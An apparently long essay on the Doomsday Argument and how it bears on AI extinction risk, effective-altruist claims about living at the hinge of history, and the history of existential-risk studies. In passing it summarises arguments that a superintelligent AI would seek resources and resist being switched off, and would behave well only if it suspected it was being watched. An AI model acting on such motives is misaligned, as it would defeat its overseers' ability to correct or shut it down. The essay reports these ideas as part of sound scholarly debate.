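The simplest way to apply the Doomsday Argument to AI is to treat AI as the cause of human extinction. The argument then sharply raises the probability of early extinction from AI, but it also raises the probability of early extinction from every other cause. If a pandemic was half as likely as AI to cause extinction at the same point, it is still half as likely afterwards. The argument therefore gives no reason to work on AI rather than on disease.

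If machines succeed us but fall outside the reference class, it makes no difference to the argument whether they killed us or we willingly became them, because human births stop early either way. In March 1999 Bostrom said that whether posthumans belong in our reference class was an unsolved problem, and added that they would be harder to exclude if a human could personally become one. That is a good reason to include uploads, which people might become, but it doesn't obviously apply to an AI that was never human.

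If the reference class includes conscious machines, a superintelligence that killed us and ran trillions of conscious copies of itself would be as improbable as a flourishing galactic civilisation. An end that leaves hardly anyone, human or machine, remains likely. The argument therefore most favours a disaster caused by a machine without experiences, though birth ranks can't show whether such a machine is possible.

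Machines could also apply the doomsday argument to themselves. *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if the number of AI systems keeps growing exponentially, an AI that considers its place in the sequence will find that it is exceptionally early. If it accepts the self-sampling assumption, it should doubt that the growth will continue.

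### What estimates of AI risk are based on

None of this had much influence on the main arguments that AI is dangerous. In his chapter on AI in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky warns against imagining machines with human motives and argues that a system able to improve itself could become very capable very quickly. His long dispute with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), was about how suddenly that would happen.

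Bostrom had strong reason to include the doomsday argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), but the book's central case doesn't use it. He argues that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He reasons about observers only in minor places, when he returns to the selection effect on evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, and when he suggests that an AI might behave well because it suspects that it is in a simulation.

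More recent statements follow the same pattern. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that companies train AI systems without being able to choose what those systems end up wanting. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), Chappell aims for as few premises as possible and argues that uncertainty is enough to justify caution and research when the stakes are so high. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent. He combined an even chance of human-level AI within a decade with a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would turn against humanity on a large scale.

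The variation in such estimates is further evidence. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that his estimate rose from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent in little more than a year. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) His birth rank did not change in that time, and the number of people ever born grew by about a tenth of one per cent. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95 per cent, and that of Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, is below 0.01 per cent. They too have nearly the same birth rank, and they argue in public about how machines will behave.

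Grace's career moved in the same direction. She was a visiting fellow at both the Future of Humanity Institute and Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*. By the time of her 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, she was at the research group AI Impacts, where she surveyed AI researchers and looked for weak points in the case that AI could be catastrophic. In the group's 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within a century.

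There is at least one partial exception, a forecasting tournament in 2022 in which experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from all causes, at 6 per cent. *The Doomsday Argument is Reasonable and Mostly Points to Longevity*, a recent LessWrong post, reports that the experts knew what the doomsday argument predicts and that it influenced them to some extent.

### Does the argument favour short timelines?

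The same post calculates what the argument predicts from 2025 if we simply treat ourselves as a random sample of all humans who will ever live. With 118 billion people born so far and 132 million births a year, the argument gives an 8 per cent chance that the last human birth will come by 2100 and a 50 per cent chance that it will come by 2919. The author points out that this is far more optimistic than the forecasts of people who fear AI.

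The most direct attempt in the recent discussions to connect the doomsday argument with AI on a human timescale came from a commenter who used a narrower reference class. Bronze Age farmers did not think about their place among observers, so the commenter counts only people who do, and dates the first of them to about 1970. If we are halfway through their history, it will end in 2082, which the commenter says matches the dangers expected from AI.

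The author's reply is strong. The class looks contrived, and it could end because people get bored with the subject, which would harm nobody. Bostrom had seen the same possibility in 1996. The commenter conceded that the argument predicts only the end of the class, but was encouraged that two such different classes gave similar answers. The answers are not very similar, since by the same method the narrow class has about a 57 per cent chance of ending by 2100, seven times the figure for all humans. But its chance of ending by 2030 is only about 7 per cent, which gives little support to anyone who expects AI to wipe out humanity in the next few years.

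*The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, also on LessWrong, reports that people cite the doomsday argument as a reason for a high P(doom), and gives two replies. The first is that people ask such questions mostly in the early centuries of science, before they have better ways to answer them, so anyone asking should expect to be early. The second is that nobody can draw a random sample from all humans until the last one is dead, so the argument requires knowledge of the future. The second reply goes too far. One commenter imagines a town where half the shops close at five, half never close, and all of them number their customers. A visitor who enters a shop at random and gets ticket 20 has good evidence that it will close at five, although closing time is still to come. But we lack a reason to treat our own place in history as random, which was Greenberg's complaint in 1999.

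Leslie's version makes an early AI catastrophe much more probable relative to a future of trillions of people, but it hardly distinguishes one early date from another. At the present birth rate, about 8 billion more people will be born if AI ends humanity in 2087 than if it ends humanity in 2027. That raises the total number of people ever born from roughly 118 billion to 126 billion, so our birth rank favours the earlier date by a factor of only about 1.07.

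## Effective altruism and the claim that we live at a decisive time

Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped start the movement around 2010. Many of its early supporters gave to charities that fight disease in poor countries, but a growing number came to think that preventing human extinction mattered even more. Their main reason was the number of people who could live in the future if humanity survives.

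Bostrom had made this argument in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. Advanced technology could support enormous populations around other stars, so each year of delay in developing it means that an enormous number of people will never live. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay loses only a tiny fraction of those potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

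MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points out that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. Even if nobody leaves it, and only a billion people live in each century, that makes 10¹⁶ people. If that many people will live unless we go extinct first, then lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation.

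### What the doomsday shift does to the stakes

A future with so many people is exactly what the doomsday argument makes improbable. Suppose that on the ordinary evidence there is a 10 per cent chance of 10¹⁶ people in total and a 90 per cent chance of 10¹¹, or a hundred billion. (Some counts of past births already exceed 10¹¹, but a slightly larger total gives almost the same result.) Our birth rank is 100,000 times more probable on the smaller total, so:

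P(10¹⁶, given our rank) = (0.1 ÷ 10¹⁶) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 10¹⁶ + 0.9 ÷ 10¹¹) ≈ 0.0000011

| | Ordinary estimate | After the doomsday shift |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 10¹⁶ people | 10% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| Expected total number of people | about 10¹⁵ | about 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Expected extra lives if we raise the ordinary probability of the long future from 10 to 11 per cent | 100 trillion | about 1.2 billion |

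If the doomsday argument is right, extinction is more likely, but preventing it achieves much less. An effective altruist who accepts the argument could therefore take it as a reason to work on preventing extinction or on something else. The summary of the podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* compares our early place in history to walking out of a box and finding the number three on it, when there are either ten boxes or ten billion. It presents this as a question about where people should put their resources.

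Imagining an even bigger future doesn't help. Let p be the ordinary probability of a long history with N people, and let S be the total in the short one. After the shift, the long history contributes about this many people to the expected total:

N × (p ÷ N) ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ S) = S × p ÷ (1 − p)

The doomsday argument makes a future with a thousand times more people a thousand times less likely, so its contribution to the expected number of people stays the same. This matters because defenders of the astronomical case often rely on the size of the possible future to outweigh doubt. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* answers the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks people have greatly overestimated the value of reducing these risks. It argues that even a 0.01 per cent chance of 10⁵² happy people gives 10⁴⁸ expected people, which would outweigh almost any objection. With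 the doomsday shift and a short history of 10¹¹ people, the same 0.01 per cent chance contributes only about ten million.

The usual way to avoid the doomsday argument is to adopt the self-indication assumption, which restores the probability of the long future to 10 per cent and the expected total to 10¹⁵. According to *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, this is the only way, because anyone who rejects the assumption has to accept the doomsday argument. Bostrom would disagree, since he can leave very different descendants out of our reference class. Only a vast future of people much like us would then remain improbable.

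One can also care about extinction for the sake of people already alive. Suppose we can't prevent extinction but can postpone it by a century. Our birth rank barely favours the earlier date, so the doomsday argument hardly affects the case for keeping eight billion people from being killed. If everyone now alive is at risk, reducing that risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. That is a very good reason to spend money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war. But the benefit isn't astronomical, so a charity that treats malaria could still do more good per dollar if it saved lives cheaply enough.

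### High risk now and low risk later

The astronomical case also depends on when the danger will pass. In *Doomsday rings twice* (2019), Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, calculates that at a constant extinction risk of 15 per cent per century, humanity would have a more than even chance of going extinct within 450 years and a 99 per cent chance within 3,000. Surviving one dangerous century would then gain us fewer than six more on average. For survival now to be worth 10¹⁶ lives, the risk has to be high enough to be worth reducing and then fall to almost nothing soon afterwards.

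The astronomer Carl Sagan used the phrase "the time of perils" for the period when a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself, and either learns to control that power and spreads to other planets or dies. Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity would survive its most dangerous period if we acted wisely in the next few centuries. Leslie thought that if humanity got through the next century and a half, it would have an excellent chance of lasting many millennia.

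The fullest statement of this view is Ord's book *The Precipice*. Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic test in 1945 and expects it to last a few centuries at most. He puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence that doesn't share human values and very little from natural causes. He reached these figures by judging each danger separately. For AI, he combined roughly an even chance that machines will surpass humans this century with about a 1 in 5 chance that humanity then loses control of its future. Both numbers are judgements about technology, much like those in Bostrom's 2002 paper, rather than inferences from our birth rank.

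### MacAskill's doubts

MacAskill believes that the long-term future matters most, but he doubts that we live at the most important time for influencing it. He explained why in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2019 (MacAskill, 2019). He measures a time's influence by how much good someone who cares about the long-term future could do by spending a given amount directly, instead of investing it. Influence in this sense also depends on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who had the power to change the whole course of history, but could not have known it, would not have been influential.

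MacAskill estimated that civilisation has an expected future of at least a million centuries, based on a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in a million. If we assume the most influential century falls in the first tenth of history, the prior rises to 1 in 100,000. Raising it to 1 in 10 would require evidence about 10,000 times more probable if ours is the most influential century than if it isn't. He compared this with a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, which typically provides a factor of about three.

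MacAskill also suspected that many people have thought their own time was decisive. If people in one century out of a hundred have seemingly good evidence of this, such evidence can raise the probability by a factor of at most 100, to only 1 in 1,000. His later chapter gives an example from ancient China, where Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". MacAskill's own estimate for our century was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, while many people he knew who shared his concern for the long-term future would have said more than 30 per cent.

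This resembles the doomsday argument, because it also treats us as a random sample of people or times. The difference is in which belief it asks us to give up. Three claims are hard to hold together:

- humanity has a vast future
- people alive now have a decisive influence on it
- we are not extraordinarily special.

MacAskill keeps the premise that the future will be vast but rejects the claim that we have decisive influence over it. He accepts the self-indication assumption, so he doesn't think our early birth rank makes a long future unlikely, but he argues that the assumption leaves open who has the most influence on that future.

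MacAskill admits that our time is unusual. Everyone still lives on one planet, where a single disaster or a single group can affect all of civilisation. The economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew by just 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He considers rapid growth the best argument that we live at a decisive time, because people are more likely to come across a decisive technology when they are inventing things quickly. But he thinks it points to the next few thousand years, not to this century in particular.

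In his 2019 post, MacAskill complained that the case for our own time rested on informal arguments instead of data. This complaint was fairer then than now, because AI systems have since made very fast, measurable progress. But that progress is better evidence that the decisive moment is near than that anyone knows how to influence it, and MacAskill's definition requires both.

### Should the prior favour early centuries?

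Ord replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that the conclusion depended mostly on the choice of prior. Some events, such as extinction or one group's values taking permanent control, can happen only once. If the chance of such an event is the same every century, it is more likely to come early than late, so we shouldn't spread the probability evenly over a million centuries.

Ord suggested Laplace's rule of succession instead. If something has not happened in n periods and we know nothing else about its chances, the rule gives it a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2) in the next one. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior for a decisive event this century would be about 1 in 2,000. Ord thought it made more sense to count people than years. He estimated that a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the prior to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per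 cent on a slightly different rule. Ordinary evidence could then easily raise it above 10 per cent.

Ord noted that Gott's version of the doomsday argument gives the same kind of prior. Under it, a thing has a 1 in 21 chance of ending before its age increases by a twentieth, which is close to his 5 per cent. Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, thus found a use for doomsday reasoning, but only for choosing a starting point that he expected evidence about particular dangers to change.

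MacAskill objected to using Laplace's rule here on several grounds. It implies that the first person ever to live should have been 50 per cent confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of successors. Its result depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the Industrial Revolution. If only three people ever live, the chances it gives them of being the most influential add up to three-quarters, although one of them must be the most influential. Ord answered that he would use the rule where the future population is radically uncertain, or where an event prevents later ones of the same kind, but not for strength. He thought MacAskill's prior led to too strong a conclusion, since it seemed to rule out extinction in the next century with almost no evidence.

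Other readers weren't fully satisfied with either prior. One pointed out that a uniform prior would have made it very surprising that humans reached the Moon so early in their history. Another replied that Ord's kind of prior would have made it surprising that they took so long to get there. A third averaged over several simple patterns and got a probability of more than 50 per cent that the most influential time was in the past, and about 2 per cent that it would come in the next thousand years.

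I think Ord is right about the main point. We already know that we live early in any long history, so we don't have to treat our century as a random draw from all centuries. The question is then whether early centuries tend to be more influential, and there are good reasons to think they do. Neither formula can settle how much more influential they are, because that is a question about history and technology.

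### Averaging over short and long futures

MacAskill's original calculation also contained a mistake: he divided one by the average number of future centuries. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, explains that he should have divided first and averaged afterwards. If history is equally likely to last 10 centuries or 1,000, the average is 505, which suggests a prior of 1 in 505 that our century is the most influential. Dividing first gives a chance of 1 in 10 if history is short and 1 in 1,000 if it is long, and the average of those is about 5 per cent.

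The same correction greatly changes MacAskill's later figures. With a trillion trillion people to come, he put the chance of being among the million most influential at one in a million trillion. Mogensen allows a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. That alone raises the figure to about 1 in 77,000, more than ten trillion times higher. It still looks low mainly because few of the people alive today could be in the top million.

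MacAskill corrected his post in March 2020 to say that he was asking about our influence if humanity has an enormous future. Mogensen thinks this changes the subject. Parfit called our time the hinge of history because humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version takes survival for granted. If we knew that MacAskill's version was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent.

MacAskill's other main argument, which doesn't depend on priors, is that people's influence has grown as they have learned more, so it will probably go on growing. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves and in witches who could summon storms, and would have done better to leave money to us than to try to improve the distant future. Perhaps we should leave money to our successors too. At a return of 5 per cent a year, an investment grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

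Mogensen replies that this argument implies that we are the most influential people so far, which is itself improbable if we are a random sample. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to count changing a society's values as direct spending. If investment means anything done for the sake of the distant future, everyone who cares mostly about it is already investing and has no choice to make between spending and investing.

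### Doomsday from importance

In the example with 10 and 1,000 centuries, nearly all of the 5 per cent comes from the short history. Someone who started with even odds and then learned that theirs was the most influential century should therefore become 99 per cent confident that history will be short. Mogensen developed this idea into a new doomsday argument in 2019, in the same month as MacAskill's post.

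He begins by defining a person's importance in terms of whichever action open to them would have the biggest expected effect, for better or worse, on the total value of human history. It doesn't matter whether they take that action. Someone who could lower the risk of extinction is important even if they never try to and humanity dies out.

Next, he assumes that our time really is decisive. Ten billion people live through the time of perils, and nobody before or after them is as important. There will be either 100 billion humans in total, if we fail to get through it, or 100 trillion, if we succeed. The important people are then 10 per cent of all humans in the short history and 0.01 per cent in the long one. If the ordinary evidence makes the short history 5 per cent likely, and we treat ourselves as a random sample, then:

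P(short history, given our importance) = (0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.98

This is the same result that Leslie's version gives, with importance in place of birth rank. Mogensen rejects Leslie's version, however, and thinks his own can survive the objection based on the self-indication assumption. (He is less impressed by Bostrom's objection about reference classes, because any reasoning from frequencies has to choose one.)

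Mogensen's defence depends on the order in which we learn things. Before you know your birth rank, you know that you are here now, at a place and time that one person occupies whichever total is right. A random person is a thousand times more likely to be at this spot in the short history, so knowing you are here cancels the effect of the self-indication assumption. It also implies that you were born before anyone who exists only in the long history, so learning your exact birth rank adds nothing. But you can't work out your importance from knowing that you are here now, so Mogensen treats it as new evidence, which the self-indication assumption can no longer offset.

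| What you take into account | Odds of the long history against the short one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 19 to 1 |
| The self-indication assumption | 19,000 to 1 |
| "I am here now" | 19 to 1 |
| Your birth rank | 19 to 1 |
| Your importance, according to Mogensen | about 1 to 53 |

The last step doesn't seem to work. Evidence can be useless even when you couldn't have predicted it. By this stage, you know that you are among the first 100 billion people, because someone occupies your place in both histories. In Mogensen's example, ten billion of them are important whether or not anyone comes after them. Your chance of being important is therefore 1 in 10 in either history, and the odds should stay at 19 to 1. The self-indication assumption cancels the new argument as completely as the old one.

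People who reject that assumption do have to take the new argument seriously. But if they have already made the doomsday shift for their birth rank, finding out that they are important gives them no reason to make another.

### Are we powerless?

Mogensen looks for ways to avoid his conclusion without disputing the reasoning. Perhaps the risk of extinction will always be as high as it is now, so our time is not special. But that prospect is also bleak, because a constant risk of 15 per cent per century would soon drive humanity extinct. Or perhaps the risk will fall for a very long time and then rise again as the stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years from now. People living then might face as much danger as we do, but they would have far less future left to save, so we would still be exceptionally important.

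Mogensen leans towards answering the argument by giving up the belief that we can do much about the danger, though he isn't sure. If we can't, we live at a dangerous time without being important, and the argument doesn't apply. He also doesn't know whether this answer would make preventing extinction a lower priority.

Such powerlessness would have to be extreme, because with 10¹⁶ lives at stake even a minute effect on the risk makes a person very important. Humans do seem to have some power over the risk from asteroids. According to MacAskill, astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and there are several ways to deflect one. He estimates the chance of a collision at about 1 in 100 million per year. Even if only one such collision in a thousand would kill everybody, preventing them for a century would save ten million lives in expectation.

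## Other origins of the field and what its historians say

Most of what effective altruists say about human extinction has sources older than the doomsday argument. Leslie first published Carter's reasoning in 1989. By then others had warned that humanity could destroy itself, surveyed the ways it might happen, counted the future lives at stake, and argued that extinction would be far worse than a disaster with a few survivors.

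### Scientists against the bomb

Few people worried that nuclear weapons could cause human extinction until the hydrogen bomb. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), the philosopher and historian Emile Torres writes that for about ten years after 1945 most people expected a nuclear war to ruin civilisation but leave survivors. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, Castle Bravo, released two and a half times as much energy as its designers expected, and its radioactive particles reached North America, India, Europe and Australia. The geneticist Hermann Muller had already shown that radiation causes mutations. If one explosion could spread fallout so far, a war with hundreds of them might poison everybody.

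In 1955, Muller and other scientists joined Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein in signing a manifesto that warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs could wipe out humanity. The manifesto presented extinction as something that governments could cause and were responsible for preventing. It also led to the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and kept scientists on both sides of the Cold War in contact. The conferences provided background work for the test ban treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

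Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945. Its Doomsday Clock, which first appeared on the cover in 1947, is related to the doomsday argument only in name. The editor moved the clock from seven minutes to midnight to three minutes in response to the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, whereas the doomsday argument bases its warning on birth ranks, which such events don't change.

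In *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, Beard and Bronson (2023) trace the "true foundation" of the subject to the scientists and philosophers of this period. Rachel Bronson ran the *Bulletin* when she co-wrote the chapter, which may have influenced the choice, but there is a good case for it. These scientists worked out how the cause of a danger would lead to its effects, so that people could interrupt the chain. Beard and Torres call this the etiological approach and find it in both Leslie and Bostrom. Leslie's chapters on war, disease and pollution belong to this tradition, and he could have written them without knowing Carter's work.

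### Soot and 500 trillion people

For more than a century, most geologists believed that natural disasters never affect the whole planet. In 1980, Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block sunlight. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea until 1990, when researchers identified the Chicxulub crater in Mexico. In 1993, the NASA scientist David Morrison wrote that scientists could no longer rule out a comet impact that "might lead to human extinction".

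The Alvarez hypothesis also helped inspire research on nuclear winter. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a study in *Science* on whether smoke from burning cities could block sunlight as the asteroid's dust had. Soot in the stratosphere would cool the surface, and harvests could fail around the world. Sagan described the danger in a popular magazine before the study came out to reach politicians and the public. According to Beard and Torres, Mikhail Gorbachev later told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence on ending the spread of nuclear weapons.

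Sagan also calculated that some 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years, a figure that follows from a steady population of five billion and lifespans of a century. According to *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the Hear This Idea podcast's summary of Moynihan's research, Sagan said that anyone measuring extinction in numbers should include the people who would never be born.

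Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* extends this kind of calculation to other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, there would be room for 10²³ people per century. If those people were simulations running on planet-sized computers, there could be 10³⁸.

Sagan used his estimate of 500 trillion future people to show how much a nuclear war could destroy. Leslie would have doubted that so many people will ever live, because everyone born so far would then be in the first 0.02 per cent of all humans.

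### Parfit's three outcomes

Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* retells a comparison from Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit asks readers to consider peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

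In 1984 the world had about 4.8 billion people, so the first war would have killed about 4.75 billion and the second about 48 million more. But the second would also have prevented every later generation, or 500 trillion people by Sagan's figures. This is the reason for treating extinction as a separate kind of disaster, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about birth ranks.

Parfit's comparison needs an assumption about what happens after the first war. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* summarises a challenge by Alexandrie and Eden, who accept the ethics but question the demography. The comparison works best if the survivors eventually restore the population to what it would have been. If the population stayed permanently smaller, the first war would also prevent a large share of future lives, and the difference between the wars would shrink.

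Beard and Torres report that Parfit's work, along with Peter Singer's, inspired Ord to give away much of his income and then to found Giving What We Can, one of the first organisations in effective altruism. Parfit also influenced the debate about the doomsday argument, since his point about coincidences helped turn Bostrom against the self-indication assumption.

### Asimov's survey

Isaac Asimov, a biochemist and science-fiction writer, published *A Choice of Catastrophes* in 1979. Beard and Torres call it the first non-fiction book on possible existential catastrophes. It came out 17 years before Leslie's *The End of the World*, although Routledge claims on its page for Leslie's book that Leslie's was the first comprehensive survey.

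Asimov's book surveyed natural and human-made disasters together, which shows that nobody needed the doomsday argument to think of putting asteroids and nuclear war in the same volume. Leslie and Rees later wrote books of the same kind, and Bostrom's ranked list of "bangs" is a short version. They may not have copied Asimov, because a survey is the obvious way to organise the subject.

### The transhumanists

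Bostrom got the idea that humanity could suffer an existential disaster without dying out from transhumanism. That part of his definition of existential risk could not have come from the doomsday argument, which is only about how many people will ever live.

Bostrom's interest in technology also came before his first paper on the doomsday argument. *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile, describes a poem he wrote in 1995. In it, a brave general oversleeps, rides after his departed army, and realises that courage is no match for machines when a jet passes overhead. Bostrom discovered the Extropians the following year, as a graduate student in London. Sandberg told Khatchadourian that reading their mailing list was like listening in on the Italian Futurists or the early Surrealists. Daniel Hill, a philosopher who was friends with Bostrom at the time, traced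 Bostrom's interest in science to an "understandable desire to live forever".

The transhumanists had their own reason to study catastrophe, because the technologies they most wanted were also the ones that seemed most likely to kill everybody. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book that made nanotechnology famous, hinted at this. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous research. Transhumanists could hardly agree, since that would also mean giving up the posthuman future. Beard and Torres explain that the alternative was to study how to develop the same technologies safely, and they see this need as the origin of existential-risk studies.

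Even Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculator has a precedent. *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with a very similar example from 2000, in which a machine destroys humanity while working on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Rees and even odds

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, discusses artificial intelligence, biological weapons, nanotechnology and physics experiments, and concludes that civilisation has perhaps a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think the figure has little scientific value but admit that it attracted attention from scholars and the public. That attention was Rees's main contribution, because a warning from such a prominent scientist was harder to dismiss than one from a transhumanist mailing list. He later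 helped to found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

Rees knew the doomsday argument, and one of his later chapters is titled "The Doomsday Philosophers", but he had spent most of the book before then on particular technologies and natural hazards. His figure also refers to the survival of civilisation, whereas Leslie's 30 per cent referred to extinction, so the higher number doesn't show that Rees accepted a larger doomsday shift.

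### Beard and Torres on the three waves

The usual reference for the field's history is the chapter by Beard and Torres. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review article, still refers readers to it. Beard and Torres name Leslie and Rees as the most notable of the many people who helped lay the foundations, but they date the unified field from Bostrom's 2002 paper because Bostrom considered all the threats together and was concerned with lost potential as well as extinction. The second reason is better, since Asimov and Leslie had already considered many threats together.

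Beard and Torres divide the field into three waves, though they don't claim that each replaced the one before. Transhumanism dominated the first and effective altruism the second. The third includes people from disaster studies and environmental science, who study how vulnerable societies are as well as the hazards they face.

They count anthropic reasoning among the methods of the first wave, alongside the study of causes. Their examples are Leslie's defence of the doomsday argument, Bostrom's papers about it, and the simulation argument. They say these arguments are widely accepted within the field, but that outsiders are generally sceptical of them.

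They are right about outsiders such as Greenberg, who attacked Leslie in the London Review of Books. But they exaggerate how widely people inside the field accepted the argument. In the paper they treat as the field's beginning, Bostrom wrote that applying the argument to our actual case would be a mistake, and Mogensen rejects Leslie's version too.

The title of Bostrom's 1999 paper, "The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking", probably encouraged the misunderstanding. Beard and Torres quote the title as if it were his conclusion about humanity's prospects. Harper opens *Elites Against Extinction* (2021) with the same paper and says that Bostrom found such attempts to predict the last human birth reasonable. Bostrom defended the argument against five objections but left open whether another would succeed.

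In the second wave, according to Beard and Torres, researchers came to prefer evidence, even very limited evidence, to "more purely rationalist considerations such as the doomsday argument". They surveyed experts, built simple models of how a disaster might unfold, or set out the evidence and gave their own best guess. Beard and Torres attribute this change partly to the influence of Bayesian probability, which lets people assign a probability to an event that has never happened. The doomsday argument is itself a simple application of Bayes' theorem, so the change was in the kind of evidence people used, from our position among all humans to facts about viruses, weapons and machines.

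### Moynihan and Torres

Moynihan, a historian of ideas, gives the doomsday argument more credit than Torres does. His timeline of the idea of extinction, which he adapted from his 2020 book *X-Risk*, includes Carter's argument and Leslie's book. He calls Leslie's book a "landmark text" for its meticulous study of the argument and does not mention its survey of dangers, which many reviewers preferred.

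He explains the argument's importance in the first chapter of *X-Risk*. According to *My notes on a very rational end of the world*, a reader's detailed summary, he says that three developments "proved instrumental": the doomsday argument, the anthropic principle from which Carter derived it, and population ethics, the part of philosophy that includes Parfit's comparison. They brought precision to subjects that had belonged to speculation and science fiction. On this account, the argument could help the field even if it was wrong, because it gave people a rigorous way to discuss how long humanity would last.

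Torres attributes the history of the idea of human extinction mostly to discoveries that frightened people. Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, follows the idea from the ancient Greeks to the present and organises the first part around a series of "existential moods". The Salon article describes four ruptures, none of which depends on an argument about birth ranks. The first came in the nineteenth century, when physicists discovered that the Sun would burn out, just as Christianity was losing influence among educated people. The second was the hydrogen bomb, and the third was the evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. The fourth is a feeling that the twenty-first century will be more dangerous than the twentieth, which Torres links mainly to climate change and artificial intelligence.

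The two historians partly answer different questions. Torres's ruptures explain why the public became afraid of extinction, and very few people have heard of Carter. Moynihan's three developments help explain how a few academics came to treat extinction as a research subject. He also thinks that the main motive for studying existential risk is optimism about how good the future could be. If so, the doomsday argument is unlikely to have been the main motive, since it makes a long and populous future much less probable.

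These historians' own positions may affect what they emphasise. Moynihan worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, and Torres has become a fierce critic of Bostrom. Harper criticises Moynihan for leaving out eugenics, the movement to control human breeding. In the 1920s and 1930s, British eugenicists such as J. B. S. Haldane and Julian Huxley already feared the collapse of civilisation, and Huxley warned in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it adopted eugenics. Harper shows that people combined hopes of improving the species with fears of losing it before existential-risk studies began. It is harder to show that existential-risk researchers took their ideas from these writers, and Harper mostly relies on the resemblance between the two groups' ideas.

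### Central or incidental?

The case for treating the doomsday argument as central to the field starts with Leslie and Bostrom. Leslie wrote in February 1996 that the argument had made him much less optimistic about humanity's future. He still linked it to the danger of extinction in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), where he says that Carter had discovered it "to his dismay". Bostrom wrote about the argument for six years before he published *Existential Risks* (2002), and according to Khatchadourian his dissertation centred on it. That work led to his theory of observation selection effects and the simulation argument, which he then used in *Existential Risks*.

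The argument also gave Bostrom a way to write about extinction in philosophy journals. *Mind* published his defence of it in 1999, though its editors would probably have had little interest in a survey of engineered viruses and grey goo. Working on the argument put him in touch with Leslie, Hanson, Olum and Ćirković, who all commented on *Existential Risks*.

The opposing case relies on the contents of the field's main works. Bostrom's 2002 paper has one paragraph on the doomsday argument and advises against applying it. Five of the paper's six references to Leslie's book are about other subjects. Bostrom took his definition from transhumanism, and most of the dangers he lists had worried scientists for years. If Carter had never thought of the argument, the paper would lack that paragraph but could still have the same definition, four classes of disaster and recommendations.

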